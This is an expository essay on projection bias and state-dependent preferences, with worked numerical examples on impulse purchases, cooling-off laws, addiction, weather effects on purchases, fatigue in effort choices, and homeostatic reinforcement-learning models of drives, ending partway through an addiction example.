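Projection bias can lead to the same purchases as a wrong forecast of future hunger. Suppose that hunger runs from 0 to 9 and that a pizza's value is 1 plus the shopper's hunger. A full shopper with an α of 0.4 predicts a value of 6.4 for an evening when her hunger will be 9. Another full shopper understands the effect of hunger perfectly but expects a hunger of only 5.4, so she also predicts 6.4 and buys the same amount.

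The equivalence no longer holds when tastes don't change evenly with the state. Suppose pizza is worth 1 to a shopper whose hunger is 6 or below, and 10 to a shopper whose hunger is above 6. The first shopper still predicts a value of 6.4, while the second, who expects a hunger of 5.4, predicts 1. Telling the shoppers how hungry they will be can help only the second. A researcher could distinguish the two errors by asking people to predict both their hunger and their choice, and then measuring both.

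Some errors about future states fit neither description. The women who imagined a harassing job interview expected to be angry, but those who went through one were mainly afraid. No value of α describes the first group's forecast, because anger is not a blend of calm and fear.

### Why people buy things they should leave in the shop

Loewenstein and colleagues show that projection bias makes people give too much weight to how they feel on the day they buy a durable good, and that over time it leads them to buy too much. A tent or an exercise bike lasts for years, and its owner wants to use it far more on some days than on others, so the feeling on the day of purchase should hardly matter.

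Suppose a tent is worth 10 to its owner on a good day and 2 on a bad one, the two kinds of day are equally likely, and the price comes to 7 for each day the tent lasts. The tent's true average value is 6 a day, so nobody should buy it. A customer with an α of 0.4 shops on a good day. She correctly values future good days at 10 but values future bad days at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2. The average is 7.6, above the price of 7, so she buys the tent. If it lasts 100 days, she has paid 700 for a tent that she thought was worth 760 but that is really worth 600.

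On a bad day, the same customer would value future good days at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and future bad days at 2, an average of 4.4, and would leave the tent in the shop. In general, if m is today's value and m̄ the true average, she expects an average daily value of

m̄ + α(m − m̄).

She overvalues the tent whenever she feels keener than usual and undervalues it whenever she feels less keen.

If she has only one chance to buy, the two mistakes are equally likely. At a daily cost of 7, she wrongly buys on a good day, and at a daily cost of 5, when she should buy, she wrongly refuses on a bad day. But she can usually return to the shop another day. Repeated visits make mistaken purchases more likely, because a purchase is much harder to undo than a refusal, and give her the chance to correct a mistaken refusal.

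| Visits | Has bought a tent that costs too much (7 a day) | Has still not bought one that is worth having (5 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 88% | 13% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

With enough visits, this customer will buy any tent that costs less than 7.6 a day, although she should refuse any that costs more than 6. She never considers waiting to see how she feels next week, because on each visit the tent seems either worth buying now or not worth buying at all.

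The result depends on her feelings changing independently from one visit to the next. If her enthusiasm comes in long spells, five visits in the same fortnight may give her only one or two separate chances to make the mistake. She would also lose less from it if she could easily resell the tent.

Economists have often attributed impulse buying to the immediacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to the present. Loewenstein and colleagues think projection bias better explains impulse purchases of durable goods. The immediacy effect can explain why someone eats too many potato crisps, since the pleasure comes now and the harm comes later. It explains buying a tent less well, because almost all of the pleasure comes later.

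Sellers can profit from the bias by using music, displays or a sales pitch to raise customers' enthusiasm at the moment of purchase, and by letting them buy quickly, before the feeling fades. They can also sell by the year what people would otherwise buy by the day. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a new visitor to a health club who takes out a membership in a burst of enthusiasm. In data that DellaVigna and Malmendier collected from three clubs in New England, members with a flat monthly fee paid about $17 per visit and those with a yearly fee about $15, although they could have paid $10 a visit.

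Projection bias is only one explanation of these figures. DellaVigna and Malmendier thought that members had signed up to commit themselves to exercise and then lacked the self-control to go. They also found that people put off cancelling memberships they no longer used. Loewenstein and colleagues accept that this procrastination points to self-control problems, since projection bias would not explain why people delay cancelling once their enthusiasm has gone.

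### What a cooling-off period changes

Some laws let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days. In the tent example, such a law removes the asymmetry between buying and refusing. A customer who bought on a good day at a daily cost of 7 may value the tent at only 4.4 on a bad day and return it. If she reconsiders only on the next day, she has an even chance of correcting the mistake. If she reconsiders on each of three days and returns the tent on the first bad one, she keeps it only when all three are good, which happens one time in eight.

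The right to cancel also makes hype less profitable if returns are costly for the shop, because customers can return goods once they have calmed down. Loewenstein and colleagues note that sellers would then do better to put buyers in their average mood.

A cooling-off period doesn't improve anyone's forecasts, and a bad day distorts them as much as a good one. The tent is worth having at a daily cost of 5, but a customer who reconsiders on a bad day values it at only 4.4 and returns it. She can buy it again when she feels keener, so the only harm is some wasted trips.

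Loewenstein and colleagues point out that buyers who don't foresee their own attachment to a purchase may wrongly think it is easy to reverse, which makes money-back guarantees cheap for shops to offer. A delay before the customer takes the tent home would avoid this problem, because she would reconsider the purchase before owning it. Many American states impose such a delay on marriage and divorce by making couples wait between filing and the change in their status.

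Delay doesn't help people who can't revise a decision later. An advance directive tells doctors how to treat a patient who has become too ill to decide, and people usually write one while healthy. When Slevin and colleagues (1988) asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to gain three months of life, 10% of healthy people said yes, compared with 42% of cancer patients. Loewenstein and colleagues interpreted this as a failure to predict how much people value time when death is near. The study compared different people, so it can't show that the healthy ones would change their minds, but the gap is large enough to be a good reason for patients to review their directives for as long as they are able.

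Feelings at the end of life also change quickly. In a study of 168 cancer patients in hospital for end-of-life care, patients rated their will to live on a 100-point scale. Their ratings fluctuated by an average of 30% within 12 hours and by more than 60% within 30 days. With swings that large, even a modest α could considerably affect an irreversible choice.

### States that consumption itself creates

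In the tent example, the customer doesn't affect which days are good or bad, but with a habit or an addiction, what a person consumes today helps determine her later state. Loewenstein and colleagues model this with a "habit stock", a running average of past consumption. The more someone has been consuming, the less she enjoys a given amount and the more she wants an extra unit.

Suppose a person has 100 to spend over two years. She starts with no habit but forms one so strong that in the second year she enjoys only what she consumes beyond the first year's level. Her utility each year is the logarithm of what she enjoys. The best plan is to spend 25 in the first year and 75 in the second. With an α of 0.4, she spends about 29 in the first year because she underestimates how much this will reduce her enjoyment in the second. With an α of 1, she plans to spend 50 in each year, as if no habit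 would form.

Over longer periods, people with this bias also come to want more than they expected as the habit grows, so under plausible assumptions they spend more and save less than they planned. Naive present bias, in which people overvalue the present and don't expect to go on doing so, predicts the same thing. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations by looking at whether people are getting richer or poorer. Projection bias predicts that people will save less than planned only while they are getting richer. When they are getting poorer, they should save more than planned, because they get used to a lower standard of living faster than they expected.

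The projection bias model offers one explanation for why people become addicted to drugs. A new user may underestimate both how much harm the drug will do and how much she will later want it, so she starts with a sincere plan to stop. In American data from a 1994 government report, only 15% of high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Heavy smokers also underestimated, but by less. Of these, 68% expected to be smoking, and 80% were still smoking at least half a pack a day.

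The error among heavy smokers is a reason for caution because they already knew what craving was like, though some may have answered just after a cigarette. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that participants' overconfidence in their self-control may explain part of the error in both groups.

Craving rises and falls from day to day. On a day of weak craving, an addict with projection bias underestimates how hard it will be to quit, makes a painful attempt, and fails when the craving returns. On a day of strong craving, she expects it to stay strong and sees no point in trying. Projection bias can therefore make the same person underestimate her future craving on some days, overestimate it on others, and fail to quit many times.

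### Weather and what people buy

Projection bias is difficult to find in ordinary sales records. A person in the model chooses consistently given her forecast, so a single purchase looks the same whether the forecast was right or wrong. Researchers need either a decision that people later reverse or a present state that clearly affects choices more than it should. Weather is useful as such a state because buyers can't control it and it changes randomly from day to day.

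In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied orders for cold-weather clothing and equipment. If customers project today's cold onto the future, those who order on a very cold day will overestimate how much they will use a warm coat, and more of them will send it back. The researchers estimate that a temperature 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day of the order raises the probability of a return by 3.95%. If this is a relative increase, a return rate of 100 per 1,000 orders would rise to about 104.

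Returns are a useful test of projection bias because people can have sound reasons to order a coat on a cold day. The cold may remind them that their old coat is worn out, or lead them to expect a hard winter. Neither reason would make them more likely to return the new coat, and expecting a hard winter would give them more reason to keep it. Return rates alone don't rule out that cold days attract different customers, such as people stuck at home and browsing, who might return more of whatever they order.

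The estimated effect is small, but α need not be small, because many people who regret an order keep it to avoid the trouble of returning it, and most customers who want a winter coat would want it on any day. To measure the bias itself, Conlin and colleagues also fitted a structural model by specifying how customers decide and finding the parameter values that best reproduce the data.

Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) studied much more expensive purchases in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*. Using more than 40 million vehicle transactions, they found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affects whether people choose a convertible or a four-wheel-drive. A car lasts through many summers and winters, so one sunny week should have little influence on which kind people buy.

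Sunny weather could reasonably have some influence on convertible purchases, because a buyer can enjoy the car at once and can judge it more easily on a test drive with the roof down. Busse and colleagues considered a range of such explanations and concluded that none could fully account for the effect. That left two psychological explanations, projection bias and salience. Under projection bias, a buyer on a sunny day overestimates how much she will enjoy the open roof in November. Under salience, the sun draws her attention to the roof, and she gives it more weight without making any particular forecast about November.

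Car sales and coat returns don't easily distinguish between these accounts, since buyers may focus on warmth when they order a coat and think less about it by the time the coat arrives. The appliance study *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* (2023) offers better evidence because its data include how people searched before they bought. Shops sold more air conditioners on hot days and fewer tumble dryers on hot, windy days, when laundry dries outside. Sales of appliances whose usefulness doesn't depend on the weather did not change, so hot weather probably doesn't just increase shopping of every kind.

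On hot days, people looking for an air conditioner searched less intensively, and the extra searches and purchases were for less efficient models. Simple projection bias doesn't predict this, because someone who overestimates how often she will need cooling should also expect higher running costs, which give her more reason to want an efficient machine. The study's explanation, which is based on memory and attention, fits the result better. Heat brings the need for cooling to mind, and people think less about other features, such as electricity use. Urgency might also play a part, since someone in a hot flat may take whatever the shop can deliver that afternoon.

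Projection bias may still have affected the coat and car purchases. But an effect of today's weather on a long-lasting purchase measures α only if the researcher can separate forecasts from attention.

### Tiring work

Researchers can control conditions more closely in studies of work, because they can make people tired and then ask how much they want to do on another day. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants choose over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, some immediately and others on later dates. Participants wanted 4% to 12% fewer tasks when they answered just after completing some than when they answered just before. Today's tiredness will have passed by next week, so it should not affect how much work a person wants to do then.

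Participants might have cut back because the session had taught them how dull the work was. If so, the lesson would last, and the difference between answers given before and after a session should disappear over the weeks as they get to know the task well.

Augenblick and Rabin also measured the immediacy effect in the same experiment. Participants chose 10% to 12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for a later date, which the researchers translate into a β of 0.83. They also asked participants to predict their immediate choices, and estimate that people understood no more than 24% of their present bias. The same people showed both present bias and projection bias, with effects of roughly similar size. The projection bias effect of 4% to 12% can't be converted into α without knowing how much more unpleasant the tasks became as people tired.

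Cerrone and co-authors, in a paper accepted in 2026, measured present bias separately for effort and for money. They show that assuming people understand their bias equally well in both can distort the results. This bears on the earlier estimates of β and of how well people understand their bias. The comparison between fresh and tired answers doesn't need that assumption, because it holds the type of choice fixed and varies only when people make it.

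In *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, Kaufmann (2021) derives some unexpected consequences of misjudging future tiredness. Kaufmann applies the formula to the unpleasantness of one more hour of work. In one example, a student, Anna, has an exam tomorrow and an α of 0.5. Each hour of study is worth 3 to her. Studying is painless at first, but after e hours its unpleasantness reaches e per hour, so she should stop after three hours.

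At the start, Anna isn't tired and expects to tire half as fast as she will, so she plans to study for six hours. After two hours she expects to manage four in total, and after three she stops, which is exactly the right time. Until then she overestimated how long she would last, but her decision to continue depended only on how the next few minutes would feel, and she judged that correctly.

A commitment would harm Anna. If she had promised in the morning to study with a friend for six hours, she would gain 6 × 3 = 18 from the work and suffer a total unpleasantness of 6²/2 = 18, for a net gain of zero. If she stops after three hours, she gains 9 and suffers 4.5, for a net gain of 4.5. Ulysses benefited from being tied to the mast because he had correctly foreseen what he would want, but Anna's plan rests on a bad forecast, so she is better off free to abandon it.

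Being free to stop protects a student less when only finished work counts. Kaufmann's other student, Alice, also with an α of 0.5, has a college application due tonight. It will take six hours and is worth 12 to her only if she completes it. The true cost of the effort is 18, so she should not begin, but she initially expects it to be only 9. As she tires, her estimate of the remaining cost rises, peaking at 12 after two hours, when she is just willing to go on. The estimate then falls because less work remains. She finishes, and is 6 worse off than if she had never started.

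If the application were worth 11, Alice would also begin, but she would give up after about 50 minutes, having lost little. The larger reward makes her worse off because it is just enough to keep her working. Kaufmann finds a similar effect for tasks that last many days. People begin each morning rested and optimistic, stop once they are tired, and may repeat this until they drop the task for good. As long as a reward is too small to get them to the end, increasing it only makes them waste more days. Even a person with almost no bias can do nearly all of the work and still not finish.

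The bias can also distort how people divide a day between tasks. Someone with two tasks to do in sequence spends too long on the first because she overestimates how much energy she will have left for the second. This could help explain why urgent but unimportant jobs crowd out important ones with no deadline. These results are predictions from a model. Augenblick and Rabin's experiment supports the model's starting point, that tiredness affects plans for later work, but it does not test the predictions.

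People misjudge other people's tiredness too. In *Failures in Forecasting* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023), workers said how much more of a tedious task they were willing to do, some while fairly fresh and others after doing more of it. A separate group, who had also worked on the task, guessed the workers' answers. Their guesses leaned towards their own current willingness to work, even when the workers' situation was plainly different. For the same reason, a manager who has just arrived at the office might ask too much of a team at the end of its shift.

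## The case for one utility function with bodily state as an input

One view is that a person has one fixed ranking of outcomes, and each outcome includes the state of her body as well as what she eats or does. Pizza when hungry and pizza when full are then different outcomes. On this view, a shopper who wants pizza at six and fruit after lunch has not changed her preferences, and neither has a tired student who drops a plan she made when rested.

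The shopper's utilities from the first section form such a ranking, from best to worst: pizza when hungry (10), fruit when hungry (4), fruit when full (3), pizza when full (1), nothing when full (0) and nothing when hungry (−5). If she misses lunch, the ranking stays the same, and only the three outcomes available to her change. The view does not require her to know her ranking well. The projection bias model, for example, combines a fixed ranking with mistaken forecasts.

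### Loewenstein's equations

Loewenstein wrote the idea in a very general form:

U = Σₜ u(xₜ₁, …, xₜₙ, aₜ₁, …, aₜₘ, t).

U is the total utility of a plan over time. The x's are the amounts of n goods the person consumes at time t, and the a's are the levels of m visceral factors at that time. The final t allows delay itself to affect utility. In this form, any factor can change the value of any good, so hunger could make a steak more attractive and a film less so.

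A simpler form links each good to at most one visceral factor:

U = Σₜ u(v₁(xₜ₁, aₜ₁, t), …, vₙ(xₜₙ, aₜₙ, t)).

Here v₁ might be the value of a meal, given how hungry the person will be when it arrives and how long she must wait. The outer function u combines the values of different goods, and so determines whether she would rather eat out or go dancing. Each visceral factor has a natural zero, the level at which going without the good neither raises nor lowers utility.

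The simpler form is testable. If hunger affects only the value of food, it cannot change whether someone prefers five songs today or ten next month. Loewenstein similarly thought that hungry and sated people would probably make the same choices between money now and money later, as long as the money could not buy food. Skrynka and Vincent found that fasting made people less willing to wait for songs, which counts against his view. The general form can accommodate that result, but only because it allows hunger to affect the value of anything.

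Neither equation implies that people in a hot state choose well. Loewenstein also thought that visceral factors could formally be treated as inputs into tastes, but that this would hide the differences he saw between visceral factors and tastes.

### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Loewenstein's equations place almost no restrictions on the shape of u. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived a specific shape from the body's needs. Reinforcement learning, a theory of how animals and machines learn to choose actions that bring the most reward over time, usually takes the rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin calculated them from homeostasis, the process by which the body keeps quantities such as temperature, water and glucose within narrow limits.

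They describe the body's state as a list of such quantities, H = (h₁, …, h_N), each with an ideal level or set point, hᵢ*. The distance of the whole body from its set points is

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

They call D the "drive". It is one number for the whole body, unlike the separate hunger and fear drives of the rival view. The exponents n and m determine how the needs combine. If eating or drinking changes the body's state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in D:

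r = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose there are only two needs, food and water, with shortfalls d₁ and d₂, and that n is 4 and m is 2. Then

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴).

For an animal that is short of 6 units of food and has all the water it needs, D is √1296 = 36. A meal that cuts the food shortfall to 4 reduces D to √256 = 16, so the meal is worth 20. If the animal is also short of 6 units of water, D starts at √2592 ≈ 50.9 and the meal reduces it to √1552 ≈ 39.4. The same meal is then worth about 11.5, although the animal is as hungry as before.

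Now let the animal choose between this meal and a drink that supplies 2 units of water.

| Water shortfall | Worth of the meal | Worth of the drink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 22.5 |

The animal prefers the meal when its water shortfall is below 6 and the drink when it is above 6. This is a preference reversal, but the formula is the same in every row. (The drink has a slightly negative worth in the first row because it takes the animal past its set point for water.)

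The square root makes thirst reduce the value of food. Without it, D would be d₁⁴ + d₂⁴, and the meal would be worth 1296 − 256 = 1040 however thirsty the animal was, much as in Loewenstein's simpler form. Keramati and Gutkin chose exponents with n > m > 1 partly to reproduce this kind of competition between needs. They cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

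A very strong need can make a person lose interest in almost everything else. Loewenstein quotes a report that cocaine addicts on a binge lose interest in food, sleep, money and the people they love. The formula can produce something similar to this apparent switch in preferences while using a single set of them. A drink that cuts a water shortfall from 8 to 6 is worth 28 to an animal with no other need, but only about 0.4 to one that also has a shortfall of 60 in another need.

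The same formula makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Cutting the food shortfall from 6 to 4 is worth 20, but cutting it from 2 to 0 is worth only 4. The formula also makes the animal avoid risk. At a shortfall of 6, two units of food for certain are worth 20, while an even chance of four units or none is worth 16 on average. This is harder to reconcile with the evidence on people. In a meta-analysis, Orquin and colleagues found that low blood glucose slightly increased risk taking when the prize was food. In this example, the certain food is worth 4 more than the gamble at any shortfall of 4 or more, so greater hunger should never lead the animal to gamble.

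### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an animal that maximises these rewards keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it discounts the future. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for a sequence of separate steps, which makes it easy to derive. Each step's reward is the fall in D during that step. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before and the body ends at its set point, most of the terms combine, leaving

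total reward = D at the start − (1 − γ) × total discounted D after each step.

The animal can't change where it starts, so it gets the most reward by keeping later values of D low. Suppose D starts at 36, and one path leads to 16 and then 0, while another leads to 64 and then 0. With γ at 0.9, the first path earns 34.4 and the second 29.6. With γ at 1, both earn 36, so the animal has no reason to avoid the dangerous second path.

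Keramati and Gutkin inferred that animals need to discount future rewards in order to stay healthy. In a published review, a reviewer for the journal *eLife* objected that an animal whose temperature rises far enough will die, so it cannot make up for the deviation later. The reviewer thought animals more plausibly discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin then withdrew their claim that theirs was the only explanation. Another reviewer pointed out that the link between reward and stability holds only within the theory, because it follows from how the theory defines drive. The proof therefore shows that the theory is consistent, but experiments must test whether animals value things this way.

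The theory can explain some actions that animals take before they are in need. In one experiment, animals received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, shortly after a cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm themselves before the alcohol arrived. Animals that corrected a shortfall only once it appeared would not do this, but Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to do it because it reduced their total deviation from normal temperature.

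Animals may also misjudge how much a food will help them. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste and smell to estimate what food and drink will do for the body, and that this estimate determines the reward. Animals would then overvalue saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. So an animal with a single, fixed utility function can still choose badly if its estimate is wrong.

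### Evidence from animals and people

Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, tested whether a change in bodily need could reverse what mice like. They deprived the same mice of water, then of salt, then of water again, and offered them drops of plain water and two strengths of salt water. When short of water, the mice kept licking for plain water and quickly stopped when they received salt water. When short of salt, they licked more for salt water than for plain water.

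Dopamine neurons, which are central to reward and learning, also reversed their response. Their activity rose when mice drank the liquid they needed and fell below its normal level when mice drank the other, sometimes after a brief rise. A homeostatic model with one dimension for water and one for sodium reproduced the main pattern across all six combinations of liquid and deprivation, which is good evidence that a single rule can generate both liking and disliking.

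The match was only qualitative, though, and dopamine activity may partly reflect how vigorously the mice licked. Ozawa and colleagues also note that different neural circuits control thirst and the appetite for salt. These circuits could supply two inputs to one utility function or be the basis of two drives.

Other work suggests that need changes the value of food. Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, describes neurons in the hypothalamus of monkeys that respond to food only when the animal is hungry. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that theories of learning must explain how the body's state helps generate rewards, instead of taking rewards as given. Both fit the one-function view, but a separate hunger drive could also make food rewarding only to hungry animals.

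*Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* compared how the same hunger affected several kinds of choice in people. Seventy people came to a laboratory in Hamburg on two mornings after fasting overnight. On one morning they drank a protein shake with a quarter of their daily calories. They chose between tastier and healthier foods, between smaller book vouchers soon and larger ones later, and between ways of dividing money between themselves and a charity. The researchers carried out some of these choices.

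Hunger raised the odds of choosing the tastier food by about 22% but had no statistically significant effect on patience or generosity, as Loewenstein's simpler form predicts. However, the estimated effects were almost the same size in all three tasks. On the log-odds scale, they were 0.20 for food, 0.19 for vouchers and 0.18 for sharing. The voucher and sharing estimates were less precise, and their direction is unclear because the published results give inconsistent signs. Hungry participants who chose the tastier food more often also tended to choose less patiently. The choices alone therefore don't establish that hunger affects only food choices.

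Measurements of where people looked are better evidence for separation. Hunger made people look longer at the tastier food but did not detectably change how long they looked at the more impatient or selfish options. In a model fitted to choices and response times, effects of hunger also appeared only in the food task.

March and Gluth (2025) had already reported these participants' food choices in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They found that hungry people gave taste more weight relative to health. A utility function can easily include a weight that depends on hunger. But hungry people also gave less weight to health information when they were not looking at it. This is harder to fit into a utility function, because a dish's healthiness doesn't depend on where the person is looking.

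March and Gluth concluded that hunger affects food choice through attention. However, they estimated that attention accounted for only 0.08 of a total effect of 0.27. The remaining 0.19, though not statistically significant, is the larger part and could be a direct effect of hunger on how much people value taste.

A single utility function would also need to place food and other goods on a common scale. *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses* found that judging the desirability of food and of more abstract things involved some of the same regions near the middle of the frontal lobe. According to the study, this overlap does not show that the brain uses identical mechanisms for both. Separate drives could also share these regions.

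### Cues as part of the state

Visceral states can change within seconds, far faster than the body runs short of food or water. A former smoker may feel little desire for a cigarette until a friend lights one. *A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (Laibson, 2001) explains such changes with a fixed utility function that takes cues as an additional input. When a cue has repeatedly accompanied a good, it raises the good's marginal utility, the benefit of consuming a little more.

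A single utility function can account for both why the former smoker would give in near a lit cigarette and why she avoids one. In an invented example, she gets a utility of 4 from not smoking on an evening without cigarettes around, and would get 2 from smoking. Near a friend's lit cigarette, she gets −1 from not smoking and 3 from smoking. She therefore smokes if she meets the cue and doesn't if she avoids it. Since avoiding it leaves her with 4 instead of 3, she would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to spend the evening elsewhere.

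In Laibson's model, people likewise make an effort to manage cues and commit themselves in advance, and they become suddenly impatient when a cue appears. Laibson also uses the model to explain how firms package and position their goods.

Walter Mischel's experiments with children, which Loewenstein discusses, suggest that cues can act on appetite. Children could ring a bell at any time to get a lesser treat, or wait until the experimenter returned to get a better one. They found waiting harder when either treat was in front of them. If seeing the better treat had only reminded them what they stood to gain, it should have made waiting easier. Waiting was easier when they saw a photograph instead, or when they imagined chocolate bars as little brown logs.

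The effect of a cue can also depend on bodily need. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, eleven mice learned that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. The researchers then tested them after a night without food or a night without water, but never both, and report that the dopamine response to the cues depended on need. A utility function would therefore have to let cues and needs interact, because adding a fixed bonus to a good whenever its cue appears would miss this dependence.

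### Can state-dependent utility fit anything?

The main objection to the one-function view is that it can explain any choice after the fact. Suppose someone chooses an apple on Monday, chocolate on Tuesday and an apple on Wednesday, from the same two options. A defender of the view can say that the person was in a different state on Tuesday. If nobody can check this, the same explanation works for any other sequence of choices, so the view predicts nothing.

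Reviewers raised this problem with Keramati and Gutkin's theory. One doubted that anyone could falsify it and thought its results came from "fine tuning of unconstrained parameters". Another asked whether it was "simply a form of utility". Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding five predictions. One is that a portion's worth should rise with its size and then fall. For an animal 6 units short of food, a portion of 6 units is worth 36, one of 8 is worth 32, and one of 14 is worth −28. In earlier models that multiply portion size by the animal's level of need, larger portions are always better. Another prediction is that if an animal will receive both something that brings it closer to its set point and something that takes it further away, it should choose to have the helpful one first.

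These predictions can test Keramati and Gutkin's formula, but not the broader claim that *some* function of consumption and state describes every choice. Researchers can test that claim only if they measure the state independently of the choices it is supposed to explain. Loewenstein proposed defining visceral factors by the conditions of the experiment, such as hours without food or whether food is in sight. Keramati and Gutkin similarly argue that saying animals seek reward is circular if reward is defined as whatever they seek, but that researchers can observe how stable an animal's body is.

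The function must also explain many choices with one rule. In the worked example, choices by animals that are hungry but not thirsty determine only the ratio of n to m, because √(d⁴) equals d². A researcher who also measured how much thirst reduces the value of food could calculate both exponents. Those exponents would then determine all the other values in the table.

Some extensions of the theory make it harder to test because they make it easier to fit to data. To explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, that doesn't depend on need. They base T on evidence about the brain's opioid and dopamine systems, but if a researcher estimates it from how much someone overeats, it can't explain that overeating. Yoshida and colleagues discuss proposals to treat financial goals as set points and to extend the theory to social needs. To test the financial version,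 researchers would need to ask people for their savings targets before observing what they do with their money.

We can use existing data on hunger and music to test the rule that one need reduces the value of other goods. If hunger makes a song worth less now, the same song should be worth more next week, when the listener will probably have eaten. Hungry people should therefore be more willing to wait for songs, but Skrynka and Vincent found that they were less willing. Another function might explain this, perhaps by letting hunger affect patience itself, but it would also have to fit the choices about food and money with the same hours of fasting as its input.

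## The case for separate drives that a state switches on

On the rival view, a person has several motivational processes, or drives, each with its own aim. A state such as hunger, or a cue such as the smell of smoke, switches on a drive, which then competes with others for control of what the person does. A hungry dieter who eats a doughnut may therefore have thought it a bad idea throughout, whereas on the one-function view she took her hunger into account and found the doughnut worth having.

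### Loewenstein's four reasons

Loewenstein distinguished visceral factors from tastes because visceral factors affect well-being directly, vary with circumstances without changing people permanently, change faster than tastes, and depend on different brain mechanisms.

All of this is consistent with the one-function view. In u(c,s), the shape of u represents the person's tastes, and that shape can stay the same while hunger comes and goes and feels unpleasant. Loewenstein's reasons therefore show that hunger is not a taste, but not that it works against the person's other preferences.

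The physiological evidence is ambiguous too. Loewenstein noted that fluoxetine (Prozac) appears to moderate overeating, compulsive shopping, phobias and drug addiction, and suggested that these conditions might share a neurochemical basis. A shared basis would distinguish them from tastes, but it would also be consistent with a single system that takes hunger, fear and craving as inputs, so it doesn't particularly support a separate drive for each.

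### Acting against one's own judgement

Loewenstein posed a greater challenge to the one-function view. He argued that strong states make people act against their own long-term interest, often "with full awareness that they are doing so". He expressed this by giving each good an actual value, which a person's behaviour implies, and a desired value, which she regards as being in her interest. He proposed that the gap between the two widens as the state grows stronger.

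Suppose a dieter judges a slice of cake to be worth 3 after a meal and 5 when she is very hungry. The rise from 3 to 5 is ordinary state-dependent utility. Now suppose that when she is very hungry, she acts as though the cake were worth 9. Loewenstein thought the extra 4 needed a different explanation. He also proposed that this gap between her actions and her judgement nearly disappears for cake she will eat in the future, so she can plan according to her own judgement.

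His evidence consists mostly of individual cases. Charlie T., a former heroin addict described in Goldstein's book *Addiction* (1994), used heroin again after a long break. He felt an irresistible craving and rushed out to find the drug, although he knew at the time that doing so was disastrous. But a person can know that an action will end badly without judging it worse overall. Charlie may have known what heroin would do to him and still, for those minutes, have cared more about ending the craving. A single utility function in which craving is very unpleasant would also explain his behavior. Charlie also had a reason to describe the craving as irresistible, because a urine test had revealed his relapse.

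People with phobias raise a similar problem. They usually know that the thing they fear is harmless but are too afraid to act on that knowledge. The fear itself is miserable, though, so someone who avoids a harmless spider may be sensibly avoiding a panic. Adam Smith's man of passion, who "hesitates and trembles" at what he is about to do, is closer to what Loewenstein had in mind because he seems to condemn the act while committing it. However, he is a philosopher's illustration rather than an observed case.

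Loewenstein also cites behaviour that bypasses judgement. One patient had gained more than a hundred pounds since brain surgery. At lunchtime, she told examiners that she was not hungry and did not want a steak. A few minutes later she saw other patients eating, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. When the examiners asked again, she gave the same answers. Her case suggests that people can eat ravenously without any hunger they can report, at least after brain damage. It doesn't show that she was eating against her better judgement, because she gave no sign of thinking that she shouldn't eat.

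Animals will also give themselves electrical stimulation in the brain's reward centres, in preference to food, water and sex, until they collapse or even die. Although this looks like a drive that is completely out of control, Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, note that animals trade stimulation off quite sensibly against smaller rewards and, when hungry, demand more of it in exchange for giving up food. Animals that valued food and stimulation on one scale would also behave this way.

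Finally, Loewenstein cites work by Libet and colleagues showing that brain activity linked to an action begins a fraction of a second before the person is aware of intending to act. This finding concerns timing, and an action that begins before someone is aware of it can still be the one she thinks best.

Loewenstein called the question unresolved and expected some compromise to prevail. His cases make it plausible that strong states can override judgement, especially in addiction. But none includes a measurement of what the person judged best, taken when she acted and separately from the action.

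### A hot mode triggered by cues

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) formally modeled the kind of override Loewenstein described. They assume that addicts often use a drug by mistake, that experience makes addicts more sensitive to the cues that trigger these mistakes, and that addicts understand this and try to manage it.

In each period, the person begins in a cold mode and chooses whether to go where there are cues, avoid them or enter rehabilitation. This choice and her history of use determine how likely she is to meet a cue that puts her into a hot mode. In the hot mode she takes the drug whatever her preferences are, while in the cold mode she takes it only if that is her best option.

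To see how she might decide, suppose a party is worth 10 to her and an evening at home 7. Taking the drug would give her 5 in pleasure but cause her 25 in later harm, a net loss of 20.

| | Party | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Early in her drug use: chance of a hot mode | 10% | 2% |
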